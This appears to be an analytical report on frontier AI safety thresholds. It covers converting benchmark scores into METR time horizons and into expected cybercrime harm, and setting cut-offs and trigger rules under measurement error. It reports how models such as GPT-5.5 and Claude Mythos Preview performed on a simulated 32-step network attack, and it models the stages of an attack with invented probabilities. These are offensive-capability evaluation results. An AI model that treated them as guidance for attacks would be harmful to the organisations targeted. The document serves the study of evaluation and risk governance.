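Converting from one benchmark usually works less well. Only 18 of the 38 benchmarks had enough models in common with METR for a comparison, and their median R² was 0.62. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, reached 0.75. The mathematics test FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models, and a high value is easy to get with so few. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning it predicted horizons worse than guessing the average would have. That is surprising for a coding test, and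 it suggests that similar subject matter is a poor reason to convert one test's scores into another's. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reports an R² above 0.99 for a similar conversion from Anthropic's own version of the index, and uses it to predict horizons for two new models, including Claude Mythos Preview.

### Why converting back gives a different answer

If a developer converts a score on one test into a score on another, then converts the result back with a second fitted line, the final score is closer to the average than the original. For example, if two tests have an R² of 0.62, their correlation is 0.79. With scores measured in standard deviations from the average model, each regression line predicts 0.79 on one test for every standard deviation on the other. A model 2 standard deviations above average on the first test is therefore predicted to be 1.57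 above average on the second, and converting that prediction back gives 1.24.

The score shrinks even though the model hasn't changed. An exceptional score usually partly reflects luck, or a good match between the model and that particular test, and the best guess for a different test leaves that part out. The second conversion treats the first one's result, 1.57, as a new measurement and shrinks it again. With an R² of 0.85, the same round trip goes from 2 to 1.84 to 1.70. Converting from one test to a second and then a third shrinks the result in the same way, so a model that is far ahead of the others looks more ordinary at each step. This raises the risk of failing to notice that a model has crossed a capability threshold.

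Solving the original equation backwards avoids the shrinkage and returns exactly 2, but the two methods calculate different quantities. Suppose a regulator sets a threshold at an eight-hour horizon and a developer wants the matching capability on the scale of Ho and colleagues. Solving their formula for 480 minutes gives 2.91, the capability at which the best guess for a model's horizon is eight hours. A regression in the other direction estimates the average capability of models with an eight-hour horizon. If the fitted models had an average capability of 2.0 (an invented figure), that regression would give about 2.78. By the original formula, a model at 2.78 has an expected horizon of a little under five hours.

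The line should predict the unknown quantity from the known one. A developer who has a new model's capability score and wants its horizon should therefore use the line that predicts horizons, which gives 2.91 as the matching value. There may be good reasons to act earlier, at 2.78 or lower, but the developer should then choose the size of that safety margin deliberately, rather than let it depend on which variable an analyst happened to put on which axis.

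### The curve from human time to difficulty

METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on METR's public data for 228 tasks and 26 models. They started from a version of METR's curve in which all models share one slope, because METR had found that it predicted unseen results best. They then replaced the straight line with a flexible curve f:

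$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

The number α is the ability of model j, and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. All models share the same f, which is a spline, a smooth curve built from several joined pieces. The only restriction on its shape is that f cannot assign a longer task a lower difficulty than a shorter one.

Nguyen and Fithian also fitted a fuller item response model that gives every task its own difficulty. The time a task takes humans sets its expected difficulty, but individual tasks and whole task families can be harder or easier than expected. The model also allows repeated attempts at the same task to have similar results. In the data, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. Eight attempts at one task therefore give much less information than single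 attempts at eight different tasks.

The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of its range, but it is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, tasks that take a person half an hour are barely harder for AI models than tasks that take two minutes. So a model needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

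A flexible curve always fits the data it was built from at least as well as a straight line does, so Nguyen and Fithian tested it on data left out of the fit. They divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from a fit to the other four. They used four scores, including the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, and two that test the 50% and 80% horizons directly. They applied each score with three ways of weighting the tasks, for 12 comparisons in total. Both new versions had better average scores than the straight line in all 12.

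Most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, many from the time of GPT-4. For some of these, the new estimate of the 50% horizon fell outside METR's original 95% interval. For the strongest models, the curves nearly coincide. The uncertainty for most individual models was too large to show an improvement, so the evidence for one comes from all 26 models together. The reanalysis therefore gives little reason to revise the horizons of current models, but it changes how to interpret the differences between older ones.

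Nguyen and Fithian took the abilities α from their item response model, which are not in minutes, and rescaled them to fit METR's horizons as closely as possible. The rescaled abilities matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996, and more closely than the new estimates in minutes did. METR's numbers may therefore be good measurements of general ability on these tasks but somewhat wrong in places as times in minutes. If so, the R² of 0.85 that Ho and colleagues found mainly shows that two measures of ability agree, and is weaker evidence that a given capability corresponds to a given number of minutes.

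### Five questions about validity

Tying ability to an outside quantity can fail in several ways, even when the statistics are sound. Nguyen and Fithian propose five questions for any such scale:

1. Do the tasks represent the real work of interest?
2. Can one number for each task's difficulty and one for each model's ability describe the results well?
3. Does the outside quantity mean the same thing on every task, does it capture what matters, and can people measure it accurately?
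4. Does it predict how difficult the tasks are for AI?
5. Does an equal difference on the scale mean the same thing everywhere?

They assume favourable answers to the first three questions and test only the last two. The time humans take on a task predicts its difficulty well across METR's whole suite but poorly within the flat stretch, and for the same reason equal ratios of time don't represent equal gains in ability.

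A threshold in hours needs to specify whose hours it counts, because measured times depend on who did the work. METR's testers come to each task without background knowledge, much as a new employee would, and someone who already knew the project would need less time. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, used the times of the five fastest solvers of each problem on a public mathematics site and found horizons of roughly 2.5 to 4.3 hours for the best models. Using slower solvers would have made these horizons longer. Human times are also missing or unusable for 29% of METR's tasks, which rely on other estimates.

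### Thresholds inside a flat stretch

Suppose difficulty rises by one unit with each doubling of human time on most of the curve, but by only 0.1 units per doubling between 2 and 30 minutes. That stretch contains almost four doublings, so it spans about 0.4 units of difficulty. For a model in the middle of it, with a horizon of about 8 minutes, an error of 0.2 units in the ability estimate could move the estimated horizon to 2 minutes or to 30. The same error on the steeper part of the curve would change the horizon by only about 15%.

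A developer that set a threshold at 10 minutes would have trouble applying it. Measurement error could put the same model on either side from one evaluation to the next, and crossing the threshold would mark no clear change in ability, because all values between 2 and 30 minutes correspond to almost the same level. The developer would also have little warning, since a slight improvement could take a model from 3 minutes to 25. It would be safer to act when a model reaches the start of the flat stretch, or to define the threshold as a level of ability and use minutes only to explain it.

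More test runs reduce the error in the ability estimate but don't solve the problem, because the curve still magnifies whatever error remains. Tasks with a different outside measure might help, if that measure predicted difficulty better than human time does in this range.

The strongest models passed 30 minutes long ago, so this flat stretch matters little for thresholds that developers set now. Long tasks are a greater concern. METR calls horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current suite, which has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the nearly straight line to continue beyond that length. If difficulty for AI leveled off between two days and two weeks of human work, a model with a two-day horizon would need only a small further gain to cross a one-week threshold.

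## Converting a test score into expected harm

METR can measure how long a task takes people by paying them to do it, but no such experiment shows how much harm would follow from a score of 60% on a hacking test. The score alone is a poor guide. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely on pass-or-fail rates, which leave out how severe a failure would be. They add that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm. To convert a score into expected harm, researchers model how an attack unfolds and ask experts to estimate the numbers for which there is no data.

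### Attempts, success and damage

Most such models start from the same formula:

$$\text{expected harm per year} = N \times P \times h$$

N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm per success. An AI model can raise any of the three. The harm due to the model is the expected harm with it minus the expected harm without it. Researchers add up this difference over the kinds of attack they consider.

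An attack usually has several stages. If all of them must succeed, P is the product of their chances, where each chance assumes that the earlier stages have already succeeded. If an attacker can try two independent routes through a stage, the chance that at least one works is

$$1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

This is a little less than the sum of the two chances, because sometimes both routes would have worked. If attackers can try only one route, the chance for the stage is the average of the two chances, weighted by how often attackers choose each route.

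The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Entry by route A | 20% | 30% |
| Entry by route B | 10% | 10% |
| Entry by either route | 28% | 37% |
| Gaining control | 50% | 60% |
| Causing the damage | 40% | 40% |
| All stages | 5.6% | 8.9% |
| Harm per success | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected harm per year | $112 million | $266 million |

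The model adds about $154 million a year in expected harm. Attempts rise by half and the chance of success rises by 59%. Neither change is dramatic alone, but together they multiply the harm by 2.4.

Multiplying the stages' chances together also limits how much help with one stage can raise the overall chance. If a stage succeeds with probability p, making it certain to succeed multiplies the overall chance by 1/p. In the example, a perfect tool for causing the damage would multiply the harm by 2.5. If that last stage succeeded only 1% of the time, the overall chance could not exceed 1%, however good the model was at the earlier stages.

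Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* treats a threat as feasible when a model has every capability in any one of several sets. A developer who tests for only one set could correctly find that the model falls short of it and still miss the threat.

Errors multiply as well. If experts put each of nine stages just 10% too high, the final probability comes out 2.4 times too high.

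### Asking experts what a score means

The most detailed procedure for filling in these numbers comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the work into six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Standard lists give 560 combinations for cyberattacks, so the researchers keep a small set that is realistic and representative.
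2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the stages of the attack and the damage per success.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers without AI, using past incidents where records exist.
4. Choose tests whose scores bear on the quantities. The researchers call these key risk indicators.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change at different levels of performance on the tests.
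6. Combine the answers in a simulation to get a range for the total harm.

To convert scores, the researchers rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five, from easy to hard. For each task, they ask the experts to imagine a model that succeeds more than nine times in ten on that task and on all easier ones, but mostly fails harder ones. The experts then estimate the chance that a criminal group with full access to that model would complete a given stage. They should also consider what else such a model could probably do.

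The researchers plot the five answers on a graph and fill in the values between them. If experts gave a chance of 45% for the third task and 60% for the fourth, a model halfway between the two would get about 52%.

Experts answer each question with a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. They first work alone, then discuss their reasons and revise their answers. The researchers combine the revised answers without requiring the group to agree.

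All this takes so long that they skip any stage that already succeeds at least 85% of the time without AI. Even a perfect model could raise the overall chance of success by at most 18% by improving one such stage. The shortcut can miss more when a scenario has several of these stages, since four stages at 85% would together leave room for a 92% increase.

As a check, Murray and colleagues secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to an expert reviewer, along with the reasons given for those three. He objected to all of them. This shows that he could spot planted errors, but it is little evidence that the other nine figures were right.

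The imaginary model is a weaker point because real models have no clean boundary between tasks they can and cannot do, so someone has to decide which imaginary model a real one resembles. Irregular bases a model's capability level on the difficulty at which its success rate falls to a preset value, such as 10%. Murray and colleagues describe their imaginary model by a success rate above 90%. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, the 10% and 90% points are 4.4 units of difficulty apart. With the slope of about 0.6 that METR's figures imply for Claude Opus 4.6, the task lengths at those points would differ by a factor of about 1,500, if the curve held over such a wide range. Anyone who combined a capability level from one method with a risk estimate from the other would badly misjudge the risk.

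### Real and simulated experts

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the procedure to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. It uses two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench is a set of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The paper compares attackers without useful AI, attackers with the best models of October 2025, and attackers with a model that could solve every task on both benchmarks. The October 2025 models scored 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench.

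Human experts estimated only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. The researchers approached 43 people, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to make 50 sets of estimates per round, one for each of five tasks for each of ten quantities. One expert gave a value three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently without noticing. Another gave the same answer for all five tasks.

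For the full set of scenarios, the researchers simulated experts by prompting Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. On the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times as large with the human experts' estimates as with the model's. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because one model produced all five sets of answers.

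Some of the results cast doubt on the simulated estimates. They implied that the best models of the time would *reduce* expected harm in two of the nine scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. But part of the apparent drop came from how they expressed uncertainty. Their ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which cut off the rare, very costly outcomes and lowered the average.

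Phishing showed the largest increase from the best models of the time, but neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so the simulated experts must have relied mostly on their prior assumptions about AI. In that scenario, the benchmark score adds little to the estimate, and measuring it more accurately would not help much.

### The spread within a level and the gap between levels

For the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues' table gives the 5th percentile, most likely value and 95th percentile of the simulated experts' results, so each range covers 90% of the simulated results. The study's charts show only the middle 50%, which makes the estimates look more precise.

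| | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total annual harm, best models of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1,749 million |
| Total annual harm, both benchmarks saturated | $30 million | $196 million | $2,910 million |
| Chance of success, best models of October 2025 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% |
| Chance of success, both benchmarks saturated | 1.3% | 4.4% | 18% |

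The most likely harm is 1.9 times as large at the higher level of capability as at the lower one. The 95th percentile of harm is 199 times the 5th at the lower level and 96 times the 5th at the higher level. If a regulator set a threshold at $1 billion a year, the harm at either level could plausibly be above or below it, even though a model that solved every task would be far more capable than any that existed when the study appeared.

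The ranges overstate the uncertainty about whether more capable models are more dangerous. Much of the uncertainty is about quantities that affect both levels equally, such as how many criminal groups exist and what an attack costs its victim. If there are twice as many groups as the experts think, harm at both levels is twice the estimate and the ratio stays the same. The estimate that harm roughly doubles from the lower level to the higher could therefore be more reliable than either dollar figure, but the table gives no range for the ratio, so readers can't tell how reliable it is.

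Multiplying the most likely values also fails to reproduce the totals. For the separate stages, the product is a success chance of about 11%, or 4% if paying the ransom counts as a stage, while simulating the whole attack gives 1.6%. For many stages, the experts' ranges extend further below the most likely value than above it, and a low value at any stage lowers the whole product.

Murray and colleagues calculate a baseline without AI by multiplying best guesses: 10 groups, 200 attacks per group per year, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million in damage per successful attack. The result, $102 million, is almost the same as the $103 million in the table, but the similarity is misleading because the two figures come from different methods. When they simulated the baseline too, average harm in this scenario was higher with AI than without it. They advise against using any of the exact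 numbers for decisions.

### Choosing the test

Murray and colleagues look for an indicator that is unsaturated, that other researchers have accepted as a sound measure, and whose tasks resemble what an attacker has to do. To make the experts' work manageable, they also want realistic, self-contained tasks that they can rank by difficulty, and marking that doesn't depend on another AI model.

The first two qualities conflict because researchers need time to examine and adopt a test while models keep improving. Cybench met the requirements well enough for Murray and colleagues in December 2025, but by July 2026 Anterola and colleagues had rejected it because the best models scored about 93%. That score is close to the higher level in the ransomware table, so within about seven months the best models had nearly reached the top of the conversion's range on one of its two benchmarks.

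Anterola and colleagues applied the same three criteria to several cyber tests. They kept BountyBench as a secondary indicator because it covers only one phase of an attack. They treated CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks based on real software flaws, as a candidate because the best success rate on the full set was about 20%. They excluded OpenAI's internal version of CyberGym, on which GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, because it uses only a subset of the tasks and nobody outside the company has validated it.

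The main indicator was the 32-step simulated attack on a mock company network, called a cyber range. The range tests whether a model can link many steps together, which separate exercises do not. It only partly met the criterion of outside validation, because no independent group had reproduced the results.

### GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview on the range

No model released before April 2026 had finished the whole attack in the results that Anterola and colleagues collected. These are the scores with a budget of 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes:

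| Model | Release | Average steps out of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |

The last two models have the same average but very different completion rates. If both of Mythos Preview's figures came from the same ten runs, its four failed runs would have stopped after only 7 steps on average. The average may instead come from an earlier evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, in which the model finished 3 runs in 10.

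The difference between 6 and 2 completions is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the two models were equally capable, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in six.

The score also depends on the token budget. According to Anterola and colleagues, each tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same amount to performance on the range. Going from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model that averaged 10 steps on the smaller budget might then average about 16 on the larger one and, if the trend continued, about 22 with a billion tokens. A result of 0 out of 10 therefore shows only that the model failed with a given amount of computing. An attacker willing to pay for more might succeed with the same model.

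The two companies' policies treated these models differently. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 as High under its framework, added safeguards, started a restricted-access programme for trusted users and published the test results. Mythos Preview did better on the range, and Anterola and colleagues think it also met OpenAI's definition of High. But Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so the results did not require Anthropic to take precautions, though it was free to do so. A shared rule based on completing the attack would have applied to both companies in the same month.

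### An estimate of $68 billion a year

Anterola and colleagues used the range to estimate the harm if anyone could use a model like Mythos Preview through a public interface. They started from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divided that cost among ten kinds of attack, assumed that AI would increase attempts at each kind by a certain percentage, and multiplied the added attempts by a success rate and an average harm.

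For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assumed 50,000 attempts a year without AI and 10% more with it. They gave the 5,000 extra attempts a 60% chance of success, taken directly from Mythos Preview's 6 completions in 10 attempts. At an assumed cost of $4 million per successful attack, the expected extra harm is $12 billion a year. The total for all ten kinds of attack is $67.9 billion.

Most of the inputs are the researchers' own guesses, which they call priors. These include how the $500 billion divides among the attacks, how many attempts AI would add, and nearly all the success rates. They did not run Murray and colleagues' expert procedure or calculate a range for the total. They also left out any benefit to defenders.

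The 60% success rate was measured on one simulated network, and real companies may be better defended. Anterola and colleagues also multiplied the chances of success at each separate stage, taken from Murray and colleagues' ransomware scenario, and got 8.4%. They don't explain the sevenfold difference. The stage values seem to come from the baseline for attackers without AI. If so, the two percentages apply to different situations, and we can learn little from the gap about which method is better.

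The range result has little effect on the total. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, which gives an estimate of $55.9 billion. The estimate for a model that never completes it is still $49.9 billion, because most of the harm comes from phishing, fraud and other common crimes for which the researchers assumed the success rates. A perfect score would raise the estimate to about $80 billion. By contrast, changing the assumed total cost of cybercrime within its interval changes the estimate by a factor of ten.

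Anterola and colleagues compare the totals with a reference level of $1 billion a year. They take the figure from a California law, although the law applies it to a single incident.

| Who can use the model | If cybercrime costs $100 billion | If $500 billion | If $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, through a public interface | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
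| Vetted users only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |

They defend one conclusion, that unrestricted public access would cause more than $1 billion in harm. This holds at both ends of the interval for total cybercrime, and even if better defences cancel all the added harm from common crimes, which still leaves about $18 billion at the central estimate. The result for vetted users depends on guesses about how well screening and monitoring keep criminals out. By the central estimate, keeping harm below $1 billion would require safeguards that cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public interface allows, and nobody has shown that any existing system does so.

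The conclusion about public access is less certain than this suggests, because the researchers did not vary how many attacks AI would add. Suppose cybercrime costs $100 billion and defences cancel the added harm from common crimes. If AI led to 2.5% more attacks on large companies instead of 10%, the total added harm would fall just below $1 billion. Each assumption is fairly optimistic but not absurd.

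A bigger problem for setting a threshold is that the estimate barely distinguishes between models. By the same calculation, the expected harm from public access to a model that never completed the simulated attack would also exceed $1 billion many times over. The calculation can therefore support restrictions on who may use capable models, but it doesn't show what score should trigger them. Anterola and colleagues base their proposed trigger on the range results alone. They would require added safeguards once a model's completion rate is reliably above zero at a fixed budget of 100 million tokens, whatever the estimated harm in dollars.

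## Setting the cut-off when the measurement has error

Anterola and colleagues propose a completion rate reliably above zero as the trigger, so a developer using it has to decide how reliable the evidence must be. Every score has some error, so a model that scores slightly below a threshold may really be above it. A careful developer therefore sets the cut-off some distance below the threshold.

### The cost of each mistake

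Let p be the probability, after the tests, that a model is over the threshold. If the developer adds safeguards, there is a chance of 1 − p that they were unnecessary, and the false alarm costs F. If the developer does nothing, there is a chance of p that it has missed a crossing, which costs M. Adding safeguards is cheaper on average when (1 − p)F is less than pM, which means

$$p > \frac{F}{F + M}$$

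If the two mistakes are equally bad, the developer should add safeguards when p, the probability that the model needs them, exceeds 50%. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off falls to 1/21, or about 4.8%. The developer would then add safeguards to a model that it was 95% sure did not need them.

The required probability depends only on how many times worse one error is than the other, so nobody has to put a dollar value on either. But people can disagree about that ratio by a factor of ten, and raising it from 20 to 200 lowers the required probability from 4.8% to 0.5%.

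Companies have taken precautions before they were sure that a model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI did not have "definitive evidence" that GPT-5 had reached its High level for biology and chemistry, according to Anterola and colleagues, but treated the model as High as a precaution. In May 2025, Anthropic similarly treated Claude Opus 4 provisionally as past its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. Neither company's threshold includes a probability at which precautions begin, so outsiders can't tell how likely it had to be that a model had crossed the threshold before the company would act.

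### From a probability to a safety margin

Suppose a threshold lies at 2.0 on some scale of ability, and a test measures ability with a standard error (the typical size of its error) of 0.3. Both numbers are invented. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, a model that measures exactly 2.0 has a 50% chance of being over the threshold. The chance falls to 4.8% when the measurement is 1.67 standard errors below it. In general,

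$$\text{cut-off} = \text{threshold} - z \times \text{standard error}$$

where z is 1.67 for a cost ratio of 20. The safety margin is 1.67 × 0.3 = 0.5, so the developer should act from a measured value of about 1.5.

This calculation assumes that the developer knew almost nothing about the model's ability before the test. Usually it knows something, such as how the previous model did. If it had expected an ability of about 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.4, a high reading would be more likely to be an error, and the cut-off would rise to about 1.8. If it had expected about 2.0 with the same standard deviation, the cut-off would fall to about 1.4. A developer can therefore raise its cut-off by claiming to be confident that its model is weak. A regulator could reasonably require developers to assume almost no prior knowledge unless they have good evidence for a different assumption. That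 would be too lenient, though, for a model that everyone expects to be near the threshold.

The score also has to be converted into the target quantity, and the conversion has its own error. If that error has a standard deviation of 0.4 and is independent of the test's error, the two combine to

$$\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.5$$

The safety margin grows to 0.83 and the cut-off drops to about 1.2. Adding questions to the test would not help much, because even a test with no error would leave the conversion's error of 0.4 and raise the cut-off only to 1.33. The margin would have to be wider still if the two errors tended to go in the same direction, for example because the testers had brought out too little of the model's ability in both the test and the study behind the conversion.

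| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Act when p exceeds | Cut-off, test error only | Cut-off, test and conversion error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 16.7% | 1.71 | 1.52 |
| 20 | 4.8% | 1.50 | 1.17 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.30 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.07 | 0.45 |

The last rows depend heavily on the assumption that errors follow a bell curve. Nobody has enough data on AI tests to know how often an error of three standard deviations occurs, so 0.45 is a rough guide for a developer who thinks a miss is 1,000 times worse.

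The same method applies to converting capability scores to time horizons. In Ho and colleagues' formula, an eight-hour horizon corresponds to a capability score of 2.91. If horizons vary between models as much as the earlier example assumed, the formula's predictions would typically be off by a factor of about 1.7. With that error and a cost ratio of 20, the developer should act when the predicted horizon reaches about 3.3 hours, which corresponds to a score of 2.67. GPT-5, at 2.65, would be just under the cut-off. The scatter around a fitted line already includes the ordinary test error of the models used to fit it, so the developer should add further error only if it measured the new model less precisely than the others.

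### Guard bands and the EU code

Engineers who check products against a legal limit face the same problem. JCGM (2012), a guide from an international committee on measurement, uses the term guard band for the gap between a limit and the measured value at which an inspector changes the decision. Like the calculation above, the guide mostly assumes the inspector knew little about the item beforehand.

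Under guarded acceptance, the inspector passes an item only if it measures well inside the limit. A common choice is a guard band of two standard errors, which keeps the chance of passing a bad item at or below 2.3%. In the example with a threshold of 2.0 and a standard error of 0.3, the cut-off would be 1.4. By the cost rule, choosing this guard band amounts to treating a miss as about 43 times as bad as a false alarm.

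Guarded rejection puts the gap on the other side of the limit, for cases where a wrongful penalty is the worse mistake. JCGM gives the example of a police radar with a standard error of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h, an officer should issue a ticket only if the radar reads about 107 km/h or more.

AI developers need both kinds of gap because ruling a capability out and ruling it in are separate claims. In the example without conversion error, a developer that wanted 95% confidence for either claim would rule the capability out below about 1.5 and rule it in above about 2.5. Between those values, it could make neither claim but would still add safeguards under the cost rule.

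Many inspectors use no guard band and pass anything that measures within the limit, even though an item measured right at the limit has a 50% chance of being bad. Some regulators make up for this by requiring precise instruments. One scheme for approving measuring devices requires twice the standard error of the check to be no more than a third of the device's largest allowed error. A similar requirement would not help with AI thresholds at present, because the conversions from test scores to real-world harm are far too uncertain to meet it.

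The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that developers can use to comply with the AI Act, also requires a safety margin. Developers who sign the code must define measurable levels of risk in terms of capability, apply a margin when they decide whether a model's risk is acceptable, and describe the margin in a report to the EU's AI Office. The margin must allow for changes in the source of the risk, such as capability gains after the assessment; weaknesses in the assessment, such as testers failing to bring out the model's full ability; and safeguards that might not work.

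This covers much more than a guard band does, but the code gives no number or formula and requires only that a margin be "appropriate". Some of the items also need to be handled differently from random error. Gains after the assessment only raise a model's ability, so a developer that expects better tools to add 0.2 should subtract 0.2 from the cut-off before allowing for random error. In the example with both errors, that lowers the cut-off from 1.17 to 0.97. Doubts about safeguards should affect the decision to release a model that has crossed the threshold, but they have little to do with where to set the cut-off on a capability test.

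The European Commission also lists the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as something to consider. This is probably the most useful item, because a developer that recorded its estimates could work out the size of its errors by comparing them with what it later learned.

### No success in ten trials

The bell curve is a poor guide when a test consists of a few long attempts and the model fails all of them. If a model's true success rate is r, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − r)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

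$$r_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a model fails all 10 of its attempts at an attack, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 26%. A model that succeeds one time in four would still fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time. The bound falls to 18% after 15 straight failures and to 9.5% after 30. Bringing it below 5% takes 59 attempts with no successes, or 93 attempts with one success.

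The cost rule gives the same number. Suppose the threshold is a 5% success rate, and every success rate was equally likely before the test. After ten straight failures, the chance that the model is over the threshold is still 57%. After 59, it is 4.6%, just low enough for a developer with a cost ratio of 20 to go without safeguards.

Anterola and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex as having a success rate below 5% on the simulated company network. Claude Opus 4.5 failed all 15 of its attempts, which is only enough to show a rate below 18%. The other two models each failed all 10 of theirs, which is only enough to show a rate below 26%. The true rates may well be under 5%, since all three models stopped halfway or earlier on average, but someone would have to work out how strongly this partial progress supports that figure.

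Running 59 attempts at 100 million tokens each would use 5.9 billion tokens, and the result would still apply only to that network.

### A trigger that any success sets off

Anterola and colleagues recognise that ten attempts are few, and want a trigger that does not depend on "a single noisy draw". They propose requiring safeguards when the lower bound of the Clopper–Pearson interval is above zero. The Clopper–Pearson interval is a standard confidence interval for a success rate that works for small samples. For GPT-5.5's 2 completions in 10 attempts, it runs from about 3% to 56%.

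The proposal does not work as intended, because the lower bound is above zero whenever there is at least one success. A model with a true success rate of zero would never succeed, so a single success rules out zero, regardless of the number of failures. One completion in 10 attempts gives a lower bound of 0.25%, and one in 1,000 gives 0.0025%. The rule is therefore the same as "act after any success", and one lucky run is enough to trigger it.

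The result then depends heavily on the number of attempts, which the proposal requires developers to choose in advance but does not specify. A model that succeeds 20% of the time would avoid setting off the trigger about half the time if its developer chose only three attempts. With 59 attempts, a model that succeeds just 1% of the time would set it off 45% of the time. So a developer that tested more thoroughly would be more likely to face restrictions.

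To guard against luck, the trigger has to require a lower bound above some rate greater than zero. One version would require safeguards when the one-sided 95% lower bound is above 1%, which takes two successes whether the model gets 10 attempts or 30. The table compares this version with the original trigger. The comparison assumes that half of the models tested have a 1% success rate and are below the threshold, that the other half have a 20% rate and are above it, and that a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

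| Trigger | False alarms at a 1% success rate | Misses at a 20% success rate | Average cost per model (false alarm = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 success in 10 | 9.6% | 10.7% | 1.12 |
| 2 successes in 10 | 0.4% | 37.6% | 3.76 |
| 1 success in 30 | 26.0% | 0.1% | 0.14 |
| 2 successes in 30 | 3.6% | 1.1% | 0.12 |

Requiring a second success in only 10 attempts is worse, because it misses more than a third of the dangerous models. Requiring it in 30 attempts nearly eliminates false alarms and still catches almost every model with a 20% success rate. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview would both have met this requirement, since each succeeded at least twice in its first 10 attempts.

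Anterola and colleagues prefer a trigger at zero because any other rate has to be defended, and because no model had completed the attack before 2026. This is reasonable, and the table partly supports it, since a trigger of one success in 30 attempts has nearly as low an average loss as a trigger of two. They could therefore drop the Clopper–Pearson interval, fix the number of attempts at 30, and have someone read the record of any successful attempt to check that the model carried out the attack and did not exploit a fault in the test. A model that succeeds very rarely could still set off the trigger, but a genuine success may worry a regulator even at a rate of 1%.

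None of these triggers can show that a model is below the threshold. Even if a model fails all 30 attempts, the upper bound on its success rate is 9.5%, so a regulator that wanted developers to show that the rate was below 5% would still need to require at least 59 attempts.

### Fixed scores and open wording

A few developers have published a fixed score as a cut-off. Magic, which builds AI for programming, chose 50% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Its AGI Readiness Policy is one of the twelve company policies covered in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The original Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48.8% on LiveCodeBench problems from April to June 2024, according to METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the leading ones.

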